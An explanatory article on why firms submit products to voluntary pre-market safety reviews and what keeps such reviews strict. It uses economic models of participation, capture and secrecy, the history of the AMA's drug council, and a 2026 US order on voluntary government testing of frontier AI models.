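# Voluntary safety review before a product goes on sale: why firms take part and what keeps the review strict

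## What is a voluntary pre-market review?

A voluntary pre-market review is an outside examination of a product before its release that the maker may lawfully decline. Makers of drugs and electrical goods went through such reviews for decades before any law required them to. The United States now asks the same of companies that develop frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directed federal agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order creates no authority for a compulsory licence or permit, and a developer may lawfully refuse to take part.

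Why would a firm agree to a voluntary review, and can a review that depends on the firm's consent ever hold back a dangerous product? Other industries have more than a century of experience with both questions.

A voluntary review is one that the law does not require. A firm that submits its product (the applicant) may still have had little real choice, and a firm that could submit but does not (a holdout) may face serious consequences. The pressure to take part sometimes comes from a gatekeeper, a third party such as an insurer, large buyer or publisher that withholds something firms need unless they pass. It can also come from a background threat, the chance that government will impose something more burdensome if firms do not take part.

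### Licences, audits, ratings and pledges

Under a licensing system, a maker may not sell a product until an authority approves it. Without that prohibition, the same tests by the same staff would be a voluntary review.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes an audit as a systematic check of records and other information against set requirements. Auditors often check a firm's management system, the way the firm runs its business to meet goals such as quality or information security. A firm can hold a certificate for its management system and still ship a dangerous product, because the certificate does not depend on anyone having tested that product. But audits can overlap with product review in practice, and the primer includes audits of a supplier's process controls among the checks that may take place before goods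 reach the market.

Someone who rates products already on sale can buy them in a shop, so the rater doesn't need the maker's cooperation. The rating also comes too late to delay the products' release.

A pledge involves no outside examiner. A stronger form is the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker states in writing that its product meets a standard and keeps test reports to support the claim. A bare promise to "test thoroughly" is weaker than a declaration because it names no standard that anyone could check. Carnahan and Phelps note that declarations are generally suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties for bad products are adequate, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. An outside review is most worthwhile under the opposite conditions: serious harm, weak penalties, and a product that nobody can easily recall.

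Carnahan and Phelps also distinguish testing from certification. A testing laboratory produces data, while a certifier goes further by deciding that the product meets the requirements and stating that it does. Some voluntary reviews end with testing and leave the maker to interpret the results and decide what to do.

### Five features of a scheme

Schemes with the same purpose can differ widely, mainly in who reviews the product, who chooses and pays the reviewer, what the firm gains if the product passes, what happens if it fails, and what the reviewer publishes.

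The reviewer may be a government office, a non-profit, a company, an association or a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body run or funded by an industry that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The reviewer has to be competent, which is hard to judge from paperwork. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014), a study of eight US programmes that rely on private inspectors and laboratories, describes a pilot in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried out six private certifiers of farmed shrimp. On self-assessment checklists, the certifiers reported, with few exceptions, that they met most of the agency's requirements. FDA staff then visited and found that most certifiers did not fully meet the majority of them. Some had inspected against other countries' standards. The FDA also assessed 28 audits, and the auditor showed an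 understanding of how to identify and control the relevant food hazards in only four.

Critics most often raise the issue of payment. In an applicant-pays arrangement, the reviewed firm chooses and pays its reviewer. This is the usual pattern in US programmes of the kind McAllister studied, according to ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Drawing on research into financial auditing, McAllister explains that this arrangement can bias reviewers even without a bribe, because ambiguous standards leave room for judgement, auditors come to equate the client's interests with their own, and a favourable report brings immediate benefits while the consequences of a missed fault are distant and uncertain.

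Ownership can create the same conflict. One investment firm held 58 percent of Curtis-Straus, a US laboratory that certified workplace electrical products, and 32 percent of Legrand, a manufacturer whose products needed such certification. The workplace safety regulator objected in 2007, but McAllister found that it had still not published a final decision on the laboratory's status by 2013.

A firm whose product passes may get a mark for the packaging, a quicker route to market, or access to something a gatekeeper controls. In some schemes it gets a liability shield, a legal rule that reduces or removes its exposure to lawsuits because the product passed.

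Failure has a wider range of consequences. The applicant might repair the product and try again, withdraw quietly, or release it anyway. The reviewer might withhold its mark and say nothing, or tell the public or a regulator. Severe consequences can make a review stricter, but they can also discourage firms from taking part. Under an FDA programme that let device makers hire private inspectors for their factories, the agency could act on a bad report. McAllister quotes an industry representative who wondered why any manufacturer would pay for an inspection that could end with the FDA closing it down. The 2026 executive order on AI sets neither a pass mark nor a penalty.

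What a reviewer publishes determines whether outsiders can tell what a pass means. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord may still be unsafe, because the standard leaves out the heating element. A buyer who sees only the mark cannot know which parts the reviewer checked. Reviewers may publish the standard, the passes, the failures, the full reports or none of these. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not released the text the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

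### Three measures of success

McAllister judges programmes by the reliability of the reviewers' findings, rates of compliance, the agency's capacity to run the programme, and acceptance by the public and by industry. For voluntary programmes, McAllister adds the rate of participation. Capacity and acceptance help explain why a programme grows or declines, but a programme can have both without making anyone safer. Three measures matter most for judging whether a voluntary review works. Coverage is the share of relevant firms and products that go through the review. Rigour is how reliably the review detects unsafe products and leads to their being changed, delayed or refused. The effect on safety is how much the programme changes the harm that products cause.

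Coverage is the easiest to count, and McAllister's figures show that it varies widely. Private certifiers issued 98.5 percent of US approvals for telecommunications equipment in 2011. Private reviewers handled about 8 percent of reviews in the FDA's main fast-track process for medical devices in 2012. The factory inspection programme that worried the industry representative produced about 80 independent inspections in eight years, among some 8,000 eligible manufacturers. In each case the firm could choose a private reviewer or leave the job to the government agency, so a low figure shows that firms avoided the private option, not that their products escaped review.

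An invented example shows the difference between a scheme's coverage, its rigour and its effect on safety. Suppose 100 new models of electric heater come out in a year and 20 of them can start a fire. Under scheme A, makers submit 95 of the heaters, including 19 of the dangerous ones. A hurried reviewer catches two, which the makers fix, so 18 dangerous heaters reach the shops. Under scheme B, makers submit only 30 heaters, including three dangerous ones. A careful reviewer catches all three and the makers fix them, so 17 dangerous heaters reach the shops. Scheme A has much higher coverage and scheme B is much more rigorous, but their effects on safety are almost the same.

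The proportion of dangerous products that a scheme removes equals the share of dangerous products that come in for review, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches and the maker fixes or withdraws. For scheme A that is 19/20 × 2/19, or 10 percent. For scheme B it is 3/20 × 3/3, or 15 percent. The result depends on coverage of the dangerous products, which the overall participation rate can obscure. Scheme B took in 30 percent of all heaters but only 15 percent of the dangerous ones.

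Real schemes also have effects that this calculation leaves out. A maker that expects a test may repair a fault before applying, so a review can do some good even when the reviewer finds nothing. Buyers may also trust a mark too much and take less care, which would reduce the scheme's benefit.

### Capture, rubber-stamping and adverse selection

People who distrust a review usually call it captured. A reviewer is captured when it comes to serve the firms it reviews, or the politicians who oversee it, instead of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the best-known academic definition, which is narrower and covers only regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards industry's own (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). The wider sense suits voluntary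 reviews better because many reviewers are government offices that answer to politicians.

Rubber-stamping is approval without real examination, whatever the cause. Commentators often treat it as the same thing as capture. Carpenter and Moss quote a newspaper columnist who, after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, called the offshore drilling regulator a rubber stamp for BP and then called this a striking example of capture. But an honest reviewer who has too few staff or doesn't know what to test for will also approve nearly everything. More money and training could fix those problems but would do little about capture.

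When a reviewer rubber-stamps products, its approvals have little to do with their quality. Researchers can test for this by submitting products with known faults or by retesting a sample of those that passed. A high pass rate is much weaker evidence, since applicants may have fixed their products beforehand. The Peanut Corporation of America case provides clearer evidence. Private auditors had rated the company "superior", McAllister notes, and after a salmonella outbreak FDA investigators learned that product tests had detected the bacterium.

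Capture should show up as favoritism. The reviewer goes easier on firms that fund it or sit on its board, or rewrites its standard in ways that established firms already meet and newcomers do not. Measuring this bias requires a benchmark for the public interest, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that no agreed set of measures or warning signs exists. Carpenter suggests comparing what regulators do with what the statute tells them to do. A voluntary scheme often has no statute, so the nearest substitute is the reviewer's own published standard, if it has one.

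Carpenter and Moss also warn against treating motive as proof of capture. Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission because it would eventually adopt the railroads' view. They point out that the letter is an interested party's prediction, not direct evidence of what the commission did. The same caution applies to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That request is a reason to look for political capture, but proof would have to come from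 the centre's work, such as evidence that officials had changed, delayed or suppressed its findings.

Adverse selection occurs when a programme mainly attracts firms with worse safety records, because they gain the most from its label. The best way to check for it is to compare the records of applicants and firms that did not apply, using data from before the applicants joined. Later records also reflect any effect the programme had on the firms that joined.

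How much adverse selection matters depends on how rigorous the review is. Suppose the 30 heaters in scheme B had come from the weakest makers and 12 were dangerous. A reviewer that caught all 12 would leave eight dangerous heaters on the market, by far the best result yet. A reviewer that caught only one would leave 19, and 11 of those would carry its mark.

### Evidence from compulsory and after-sale schemes

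Pure cases of voluntary pre-market review are scarce, and some of the best evidence comes from related schemes that were compulsory or that reviewed things already in use. Boiler inspectors visited boilers in service, reviewers of nuclear power stations visit running plants, and privacy seals went to websites already open to the public. The one large field experiment on who should pay the inspector took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution audits were compulsory.

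Compulsory schemes provide a good deal of evidence about how reviewers behave, because an inspector who depends on a client's fee faces the same temptation to be lenient whether the law or an insurer sent the client. They provide much less evidence about why firms take part, since the law requires them to. Findings about strictness also need some adjustment, though the direction is debatable. Laxity might be worse in a voluntary scheme, because firms can put pressure on the reviewer by threatening to leave. But a voluntary mark is worth paying for only while people trust it, so its owner has a reason to be strict that a reviewer with guaranteed clients may lack.

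When a scheme covers products in use, anyone can compare accidents and breaches with what the reviewer concluded, which makes these schemes easier to study. The successes of pre-market review are hard to count because a product that a reviewer kept off the market has no accident record.

### The main schemes

| Scheme (US) | Dates | Reviewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boiler inspection | From 1866 | Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company | States adopted compulsory boiler codes in the early 20th century |
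| Electrical goods testing | From 1894 | Underwriters Laboratories, with insurers' backing | Local codes and federal workplace rules came to require tested goods |
| Drug acceptance programme | 1905–1955 | American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry | Federal law required safety review of new drugs from 1938; the association later ended its programme |
| Nuclear plant reviews | From 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body | All operators of nuclear power plants joined; reviews continue alongside federal regulation |
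| Responsible Care (chemicals) | From 1988 | Chemical industry's trade association; outside auditors later | Early members improved no faster than non-members |
| Genetically modified crop consultations | From the 1990s | FDA | Nearly all developers take part |
| Food ingredient safety notices | From 1997 | FDA | Many makers rely on their own safety judgement and send no notice |
| Online privacy seals | From 1997 | TRUSTe, at first a non-profit and later a company | Federal regulators charged it in 2014 with skipping promised annual rechecks |
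| Private review of medical devices | From the late 1990s | Firms accredited by the FDA | About 8 percent of eligible-process reviews in 2012, by McAllister's account; the FDA did the rest |

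## When does it pay a firm to submit its product?

A firm submits its product when it expects to gain more from the review than it loses. It may gain extra sales, lower insurance and legal costs, and a smaller chance that government will impose something more expensive. It has to weigh these gains against fees, staff time, a later launch, the risk that trade secrets leak, and the damage if the product fails the review.

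### The firm's calculation

Let p be the probability that the product passes. A pass brings the firm extra profit S from sales and saves it L on liability and insurance, both compared with selling the same product unreviewed. A mandate would cost the firm M. Its probability is q₀ if the firm stays out and q₁, which is lower, if the firm takes part. Whatever the result, the firm pays F in fees, T in staff time, D in profit lost to delay and X for the exposure of its secrets. If the product fails, the firm loses a further K through repairs, bad publicity or a regulator's attention. It pays to submit when

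p(S + L) + (q₀ − q₁)M > F + T + D + X + (1 − p)K

Suppose two heater makers, one strong and one weak, differ only in their chance of passing the review. For either firm, a pass brings $5 million in sales and saves $1 million in liability. Taking part also lowers the chance of a mandate by two percentage points, and a mandate would cost the firm $20 million. The review costs $0.2 million in fees, $0.3 million in staff time, $1 million in delay and $0.5 million in exposed secrets. A failure costs $4 million.

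| $ million | Strong firm (90% chance of passing) | Weak firm (40% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales and liability gains | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower risk of a mandate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fees, staff time, delay, secrets | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Expected cost of failing | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Net result | +3.4 | −1.6 |

The strong firm applies and the weak firm stays away. With these figures the break-even chance of passing is 56 percent.

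Small changes can reverse the pattern. If buyers already trust the strong firm's name, a mark might add only $1 million to its sales, and the firm would lose $0.2 million by applying. If a lenient reviewer gave the weak firm a 90 percent chance of passing, applying would be as profitable for it as for the strong firm. The inequality can therefore hold whether a programme is full of careful firms or careless ones.

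### What buyers infer from silence

The value of a mark depends partly on what buyers think of products without one. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that, under certain conditions, buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, so sellers disclose what they know. Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom analysed similar games of persuasion in the same year.

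In Grossman's example, a seller offers closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller is allowed to keep quiet but not to lie. A seller with three apples in a box could have said "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. By the same logic, a buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

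Suppose a third of heaters are good, a third are middling and a third are poor, and buyers would pay $100, $50 and $30 for them if they could tell which was which. Suppose also that an accurate test is free. If no maker tests, buyers pay the average, $60. The maker of good heaters therefore has its product tested and charges $100. The untested heaters are now worth only $40 on average, so the maker of middling heaters has its product tested too and charges $50. Buyers then pay $30 for the untested heaters, which are all poor, so every maker except the worst has a reason to disclose its product's quality.

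Grossman considered this fairly obvious for a market that new sellers can freely enter. The more surprising result is that a monopolist also discloses everything if buyers reason this way, even when its customers will never deal with it again and it therefore has the strongest motive to mislead them.

The argument holds only under demanding conditions. Sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must know that sellers know it. A firm that has never tested for a hazard may say nothing because it doesn't know, and it may prefer not to find out. Claims must also be cheap to communicate and to check after the sale. Grossman notes that a diamond's weight meets that condition but a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not. Many safety claims are closer to the doctor's. A reviewer can help by turning such a claim into one that buyers can check, but the review costs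 money.

If testing costs $25 per heater, the maker of good heaters still gains by testing, because it keeps $75 instead of $60. The maker of middling heaters would keep only $25, less than the $30 that buyers pay even for a heater they believe is poor, so it does not test, and unravelling stops after one step. Untested heaters then sell for $40, and buyers can no longer treat a missing mark as proof of a bad product. If the test cost more than $70, no maker would use it.

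Errors in the test can make the mark less valuable to buyers. If equal numbers of good and poor heaters are tested, and the reviewer passes all the good ones and half the poor ones, a heater with the mark is worth about $77 to a buyer instead of $100. A reviewer who wrongly fails sound products gives their makers a reason not to submit them, since a false failure could leave a maker worse off than not submitting at all.

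Buyers also have to notice the mark that shows a product has passed. If three quarters of them never look for it and pay $60 for any heater, while the rest pay $100 for a marked one, a test raises the average price of a good heater from $60 to $70. If the test costs $25, even the best maker won't submit its heater. This is one reason gatekeepers such as insurers and large retailers matter so much. A single buyer who checks for the mark and places a large order can make testing worthwhile even if thousands of shoppers ignore it.

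Grossman also considered warranties as a substitute for disclosure. When quality is hard to describe but breakdowns are easy to see, a seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less. This works well for a toaster that stops heating, but less well for a product that could do more damage than its maker could pay for, or cause an illness that nobody can trace to it.

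### Avoiding a mandate

Firms may also take part for political reasons. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied deals in which a polluter accepts a standard because it might otherwise face legislation. In the simplest version the firm accepts any voluntary standard that costs it no more than the probability of a mandate multiplied by the mandate's cost:

cost of voluntary standard ≤ q₀ × M

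If there is a 25 percent chance of a mandate that would cost the firm $40 million, the firm will spend up to $10 million on a voluntary standard. If the chance falls to 5 percent, it will spend no more than $2 million. A regulator who wants safety measures costing $15 million has to make the mandate at least 37.5 percent likely. When the threat is weak, even skilled negotiators cannot get a strict standard. A firm that bargains well will pay less than the maximum it would accept.

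A regulator may accept a standard that costs the firm a quarter as much as the mandate, partly because the last improvements are usually the most expensive. If costs rise with the square of strictness, $10 million buys half the mandate's protection, while legislation with a 25 percent chance of passing offers only a quarter of it on average. The regulator gets more protection than it could expect from legislation, gets it with certainty, and avoids a legislative fight. The firm pays no more than it expected to pay anyway. Segerson and Miceli showed in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. They also found that a more likely mandate generally leads to a stricter agreement, and that a sufficiently likely one can, but need not, lead to the best level of protection for society.

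Segerson and Miceli treated the probability of a law as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise it by working harder to persuade legislators, and the firm acts first. If the firm makes modest improvements on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts in less effort, so a law becomes less likely. Suppose our firm spends $1 million on early measures and the chance of the $40 million mandate drops from 25 to 15 percent. The most it will now accept is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 1, or $6.85 million in total, instead of $10 million.

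In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, these early improvements make society worse off when the regulator then negotiates an agreement, and better off when legislation is the regulator's only option. The finding depends on how the model is set up, and they point out that an earlier model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell gives the opposite result. In that model, the regulator tries legislation first and subsidises a voluntary agreement only if legislation fails. Still, the mechanism is plausible for safety reviews. An industry that sets up an easy review before anyone asks for one may be doing so to avoid a stricter one.

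### Leaving the effort to rivals

A threat against a whole industry is harder to use than a threat against one firm, because if enough firms take part to satisfy the government, those that stayed out also escape the mandate at no cost. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical polluting firms. Each would emit 10 units if left alone. The regulator wants a total of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms miss that target. If both take part, each cuts to 8 units. If only one does, it has to cut to 6. The table gives each firm's profit after any tax, with firm 1 first.

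| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 earns more by staying out (100 instead of 96). If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns more by taking part (84 instead of 64). In the stable outcome, therefore, one firm makes all the cuts and the other benefits without making any. The industry meets its target and avoids the tax, but the cuts cost more than they need to because one firm has to make the expensive last reductions. Before tax, the two firms earn 184 together, compared with 192 if the tax had spread the cuts evenly.

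A stricter target makes cooperation fragile. When Dawson and Segerson lower the limit to 12 units, a firm that takes part alone earns 36, the same as it would earn under the tax. It is then also a stable outcome for both firms to stay out, and the voluntary approach may collapse.

In Dawson and Segerson's model, when there are larger numbers of firms, some generally take part and the rest do not. Their paper cites a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency thought this might do little harm to the environmental results but could make the agreements unstable.

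Under a pollution target, a clean factory can make up for a dirty one, but extra safety tests on one company's heater do nothing to stop a rival's heater from catching fire. A government that cares about the most dangerous product will therefore not be satisfied with a few diligent participants. That can reduce free-riding. Suppose an industry has ten firms, a mandate would cost each of them $40 million, and the chance of a mandate falls from 25 to 5 percent only if all ten take part. When nine have joined, the tenth has a strong reason to join because doing so cuts its expected cost by $8 million. But if two firms are still outside, neither gains anything by joining alone, and even a single holdout can keep the chance of a mandate high for everyone.

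There is some evidence that relatively modest voluntary programmes can make people less inclined to seek tougher regulation, but only when nearly all companies in the industry have joined. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials.

The effect on public support for regulation may be very small, however. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a later replication that found no effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the experimental information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result. Officials may respond more strongly than voters, in which case firms could still gain from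 a joint programme. But for most individual firms, (q₀ − q₁)M is probably close to zero unless their own decision determines whether the industry's participation looks complete.

### Choosing a reviewer

Where several reviewers compete, the firm also chooses which one to approach. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), a tougher reviewer is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more people. The firm therefore does best to choose the most lenient reviewer whose approval will still convince users.

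Suppose a buyer gains $40 from a safe heater and loses $100 from a dangerous one. Buyers think 65 percent of brand A's heaters are safe, so without a review they expect to lose money and do not buy. A lenient reviewer passes every safe heater and half of the dangerous ones. For every 100 of brand A's heaters reviewed, buyers expect to gain $2,600 from the safe ones that pass and lose $1,750 from the dangerous ones that pass. The lenient reviewer's safety mark is therefore enough to persuade them to buy, and brand A has no reason to seek a stricter one. Buyers think only 50 percent of brand B's heaters are safe. The lenient mark would not persuade them to buy brand B, because they would expect to gain $2,000 and lose $2,500. Brand B has to go to a stricter reviewer who passes only a fifth of dangerous heaters.

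The better a product's reputation, the more lenient the reviewer its maker can use. Lerner and Tirole also allow reviewers to demand changes as a condition of approval, and find that makers of more attractive products concede less. This may help explain how a trusted company with a popular product can get away with a superficial review.

A firm sometimes does better with a tougher reviewer than it needs. Gill and Sgroi (2008), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, assume that the firm can change its price after the result and that buyers have some information of their own. The firm then chooses either the toughest reviewer available or the softest. When buyers know little about a new kind of product and do not start with a high opinion of it, a pass from the toughest reviewer has the most effect and lets the firm charge a much higher price. When buyers are already well informed,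 the firm usually prefers the softest. Gill and Sgroi mention Gearbox Software, a video game studio that invited the review site Gamespy to preview its 2003 computer version of *Halo*, even though Gamespy had been one of the few sites not to give the original near-perfect marks.

Both models assume that buyers know how strict each reviewer is, but a shopper comparing two unfamiliar logos usually doesn't. If buyers can't tell a strict reviewer's mark from a lenient one's, the strict reviewer offers firms a lower chance of passing and no extra sales, so firms have a strong reason to choose the lenient one. A reviewer that depends on firms' applications will then be under pressure to relax its standards.

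### Keeping failures secret

Reviewers commonly keep the names of rejected applicants secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) lists scientific journals, bond rating agencies and organic food certifiers among those that usually do. In bond markets, an issuer that disliked a proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might never publish the rating.

The obvious reason to keep failures confidential is that applicants want secrecy. In the heater example, a failure costs the firm $4 million. If the reviewer keeps it confidential and the firm pays only for repairs, the cost might fall to $1 million. The weak firm would then gain $0.2 million by applying instead of losing $1.6 million. Secrecy can therefore bring in the firms whose products most need examination, which does some good if they repair the faults. But in a voluntary scheme, a firm may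 also fail in private and sell the product anyway. Farhi and colleagues' model excludes that possibility by assuming that buyers won't consider an uncertified product.

Farhi and colleagues identify two further reasons for a prestigious reviewer with market power to keep rejections secret. Secrecy makes rival reviewers less attractive, because buyers suspect that any product with a lesser mark has already failed elsewhere. Publishing rejections would also do little to help the reviewer charge its most confident applicants more, since they are the least afraid of failing.

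Secrecy can still leave firms worse off as a group. Suppose a firm's product has a 40 percent chance of being excellent and a 60 percent chance of being merely acceptable. Buyers will pay $100 million in total for a product they know to be excellent, $40 million for one they know to be acceptable, and $64 million when they can't tell. A top reviewer certifies only excellent products, and an ordinary reviewer certifies both kinds. A firm that fails with the top reviewer can go to the ordinary one, but the delay costs it a tenth of its revenue.

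If every other firm goes straight to the ordinary reviewer, a firm that secretly tries the top one first can expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 64, or about $75 million, compared with $64 million if it does the same as the others. So every firm tries the top reviewer first. Buyers then realise that the top reviewer has rejected any product with an ordinary mark, and they pay only $40 million for it. Each firm now expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 40, or about $62 million, which is less than the $64 million it would have had if no firm had tried the top reviewer.

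A rule that made the top reviewer publish its rejections would solve the firms' problem. Trying the top reviewer first would bring a firm only $62 million, even if no other firm did so, so every firm would go directly to the ordinary reviewer for $64 million. But buyers would no longer learn which products are excellent. This is why Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory openness never hurts sellers as a group but may or may not help buyers. They add that the case for openness is stronger when buyers are naive, as people who take a safety mark at face value may well be.

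Changing who pays for the review would not by itself stop reviewers from hiding rejections. In one model, reviewers hide rejections because sellers choose the reviewer, and they still do so when buyers pay the fees.

### Strictness and participation

A stricter standard makes a mark more valuable and harder to earn. Suppose that applying costs $2 million and a confidential failure costs another $1 million, leaving aside the risk of a mandate. Under a lenient standard, the mark is worth $3 million to any firm that earns it. The strong firm has a 95 percent chance of passing and the weak firm an 80 percent chance, so they expect to gain $0.8 million and $0.2 million respectively, and both apply. If the reviewer tightens the standard, the mark's value rises to $8 million. The strong firm's chance falls to 80 percent, but its expected gain rises to $4.2 million. The weak firm's chance falls to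 20 percent. It would now expect to lose $1.2 million by applying, so it sells its heaters without review.

Grades could reduce the conflict by giving weaker firms a rating they can earn. Farhi and colleagues find that grading is more likely when it costs little and when applicants are in a hurry. Grading also requires that firms gain more from being recognized as excellent than they lose from being exposed as ordinary. A firm with a mediocre safety record may prefer a simple pass to a published C.

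The other way to keep the weak firm in the review is to make staying out more expensive. If an insurer or a large retailer imposed a penalty of more than $1.2 million on firms that did not apply, the weak firm would submit its heater to the strict reviewer.

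## How did a medical association get drug makers to submit their products?

Drug makers wanted to advertise in the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), which doctors across the country read. In 1905 the AMA set up the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, a committee of experts that examined medicines, and the journal refused to advertise products the Council had not accepted. The arrangement lasted until 1955.

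Federal law in 1905 required no proof that a medicine was safe or that it worked. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited false labels, but prosecutions did little to deter makers of patent medicines because fraud was often hard to prove, as Ryan explains in *Drug Advertising Pre and Post Pure Food and Drug Act*. The Act also did not cover advertising separate from the package. In *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, Morris Fishbein, who edited the AMA's journal from 1924 to 1949, gave this gap as the reason the association's reviews were necessary.

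The Council reviewed "ethical" proprietaries, the branded medicines that makers promoted to doctors. A separate AMA bureau investigated patent medicines sold directly to the public. Many ethical products were already on sale when the Council examined them, so a refusal kept a product out of the journal but did not stop its sale.

### The ten rules

In *Letter from Chicago*, Simmons (1905) announced the Council, which was technically an advisory committee on the journal's advertising pages. But it would judge medicines whether or not their makers wanted to advertise, and list the approved ones in a book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. ("Nonofficial" drugs had no entry in the official pharmacopoeia.) The journal would apply the same standard to products mentioned in its articles. The 15 founding members included Harvey Wiley and Lyman Kebler, government chemists whose bureau later enforced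 the 1906 Act.

*The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919), by the Council's secretary, set out the ten rules a product had to meet.

| Rule | What the Council required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The maker discloses the amounts of the ingredients, for publication |
| 2 | The maker supplies methods for checking the composition |
| 3 and 4 | No advertising to the public, whether direct or indirect (for example, by naming diseases on the label) |
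| 5 | True statements about where the product comes from |
| 6 | No unwarranted, exaggerated or misleading claims about what it does for patients |
| 7 | Amounts of poisonous ingredients on the label |
| 8 | A name that does not mislead, suggest a use or disguise an established drug |
| 9 | Notice of any patent |
| 10 | A product that is not useless, irrational or a trivial variation on an existing drug |

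A maker could keep its manufacturing process secret unless the Council needed the details to judge the product's composition, so applying carried less risk of exposing trade secrets.

The AMA's laboratory checked whether products contained what their makers claimed. Puckner gave the example of Venarsen, an arsenic drug that doctors injected into patients' veins. Its maker described it only as a comparatively nontoxic organic arsenic compound, and some doctors thought it was similar to salvarsan, a syphilis treatment. The arsenic in Venarsen was in the form of sodium cacodylate, which Puckner called notoriously inactive.

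Chemical analysis could not show whether a drug worked. The Council asked only that a new product show promise of therapeutic value, and its rules did not require a clinical trial. Makers could usually produce many testimonials, and Puckner found it "often almost embarrassing" to dismiss the word of a well-meaning doctor. Most of what anyone knew about proprietary drugs came from the firms that sold them or from research those firms had prompted. The Council guarded against its own mistakes by accepting most products for three years and then examining them again.

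### Refusals and holdouts

Before rejecting a product for good, the Council told the maker what was wrong with it. The maker could remove most objections by disclosing an ingredient, changing a name or toning down a claim, but no such change could make a worthless product acceptable. If the maker would not or could not comply, the Council sent a report to the journal for publication and later reprinted it in an annual volume, whereas many certifiers keep failures secret.

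By 1919, according to Puckner, the Council had examined all of the more important or widely promoted proprietaries, including those whose makers had never submitted them. Fear of a damaging result, one of the usual reasons for not applying, was therefore no longer a reason for a prominent firm to stay out, since it might get such a result anyway. An obscure firm could still hope that the Council would overlook it.

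Puckner gave no totals for acceptances and refusals. Any pass rate would also mix products that makers submitted with others that the Council examined on its own initiative.

The holdouts included respectable firms. Puckner wrote that some companies had earned doctors' confidence with high-quality pills, tablets and tinctures, then used that goodwill to sell proprietary products with extravagant claims. Some of these products had real therapeutic value and failed review only because their makers would not follow the rules. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which makers with good reputations concede less to reviewers. Most proprietary firms bitterly opposed the rule against indirect advertising, arguing that labels should name diseases because many doctors dispensed their own drugs.

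Firms that refused to submit their products could also outspend the Council. The Council printed its objections to a product once, while the maker praised it repeatedly through advertisements, company magazines and travelling salesmen. Puckner estimated that for every dollar spent on "rational medicine", thousands were spent promoting preparations that did harm or wasted money.

Even so, Puckner reported some changes in makers' behaviour. When the Council began work, firms commonly published chemical formulas that a chemist could see at a glance were impossible. By 1919 few makers openly kept their mixtures' ingredients secret, and fewer products broke the rule on labels. The Council may not deserve all the credit, because a later amendment to the 1906 Act had made firms responsible for the therapeutic claims on their labels. Some makers had also learned to evade the rules by publishing formulas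 that were correct but left out what mattered, or by dropping all medical claims from the label to look ethical. Puckner had a stake in the Council's success, but these admissions make his account more believable.

### How far the advertising ban reached

One journal's refusal would have been a modest penalty if makers could advertise everywhere else. The AMA therefore passed a resolution asking other medical journals to refuse advertisements for unofficial remedies that the Council had not approved. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908), a hostile commentary, predicted that state medical society journals would treat the resolution as something like an order but would not widely obey it, and that independent journals would ignore it.

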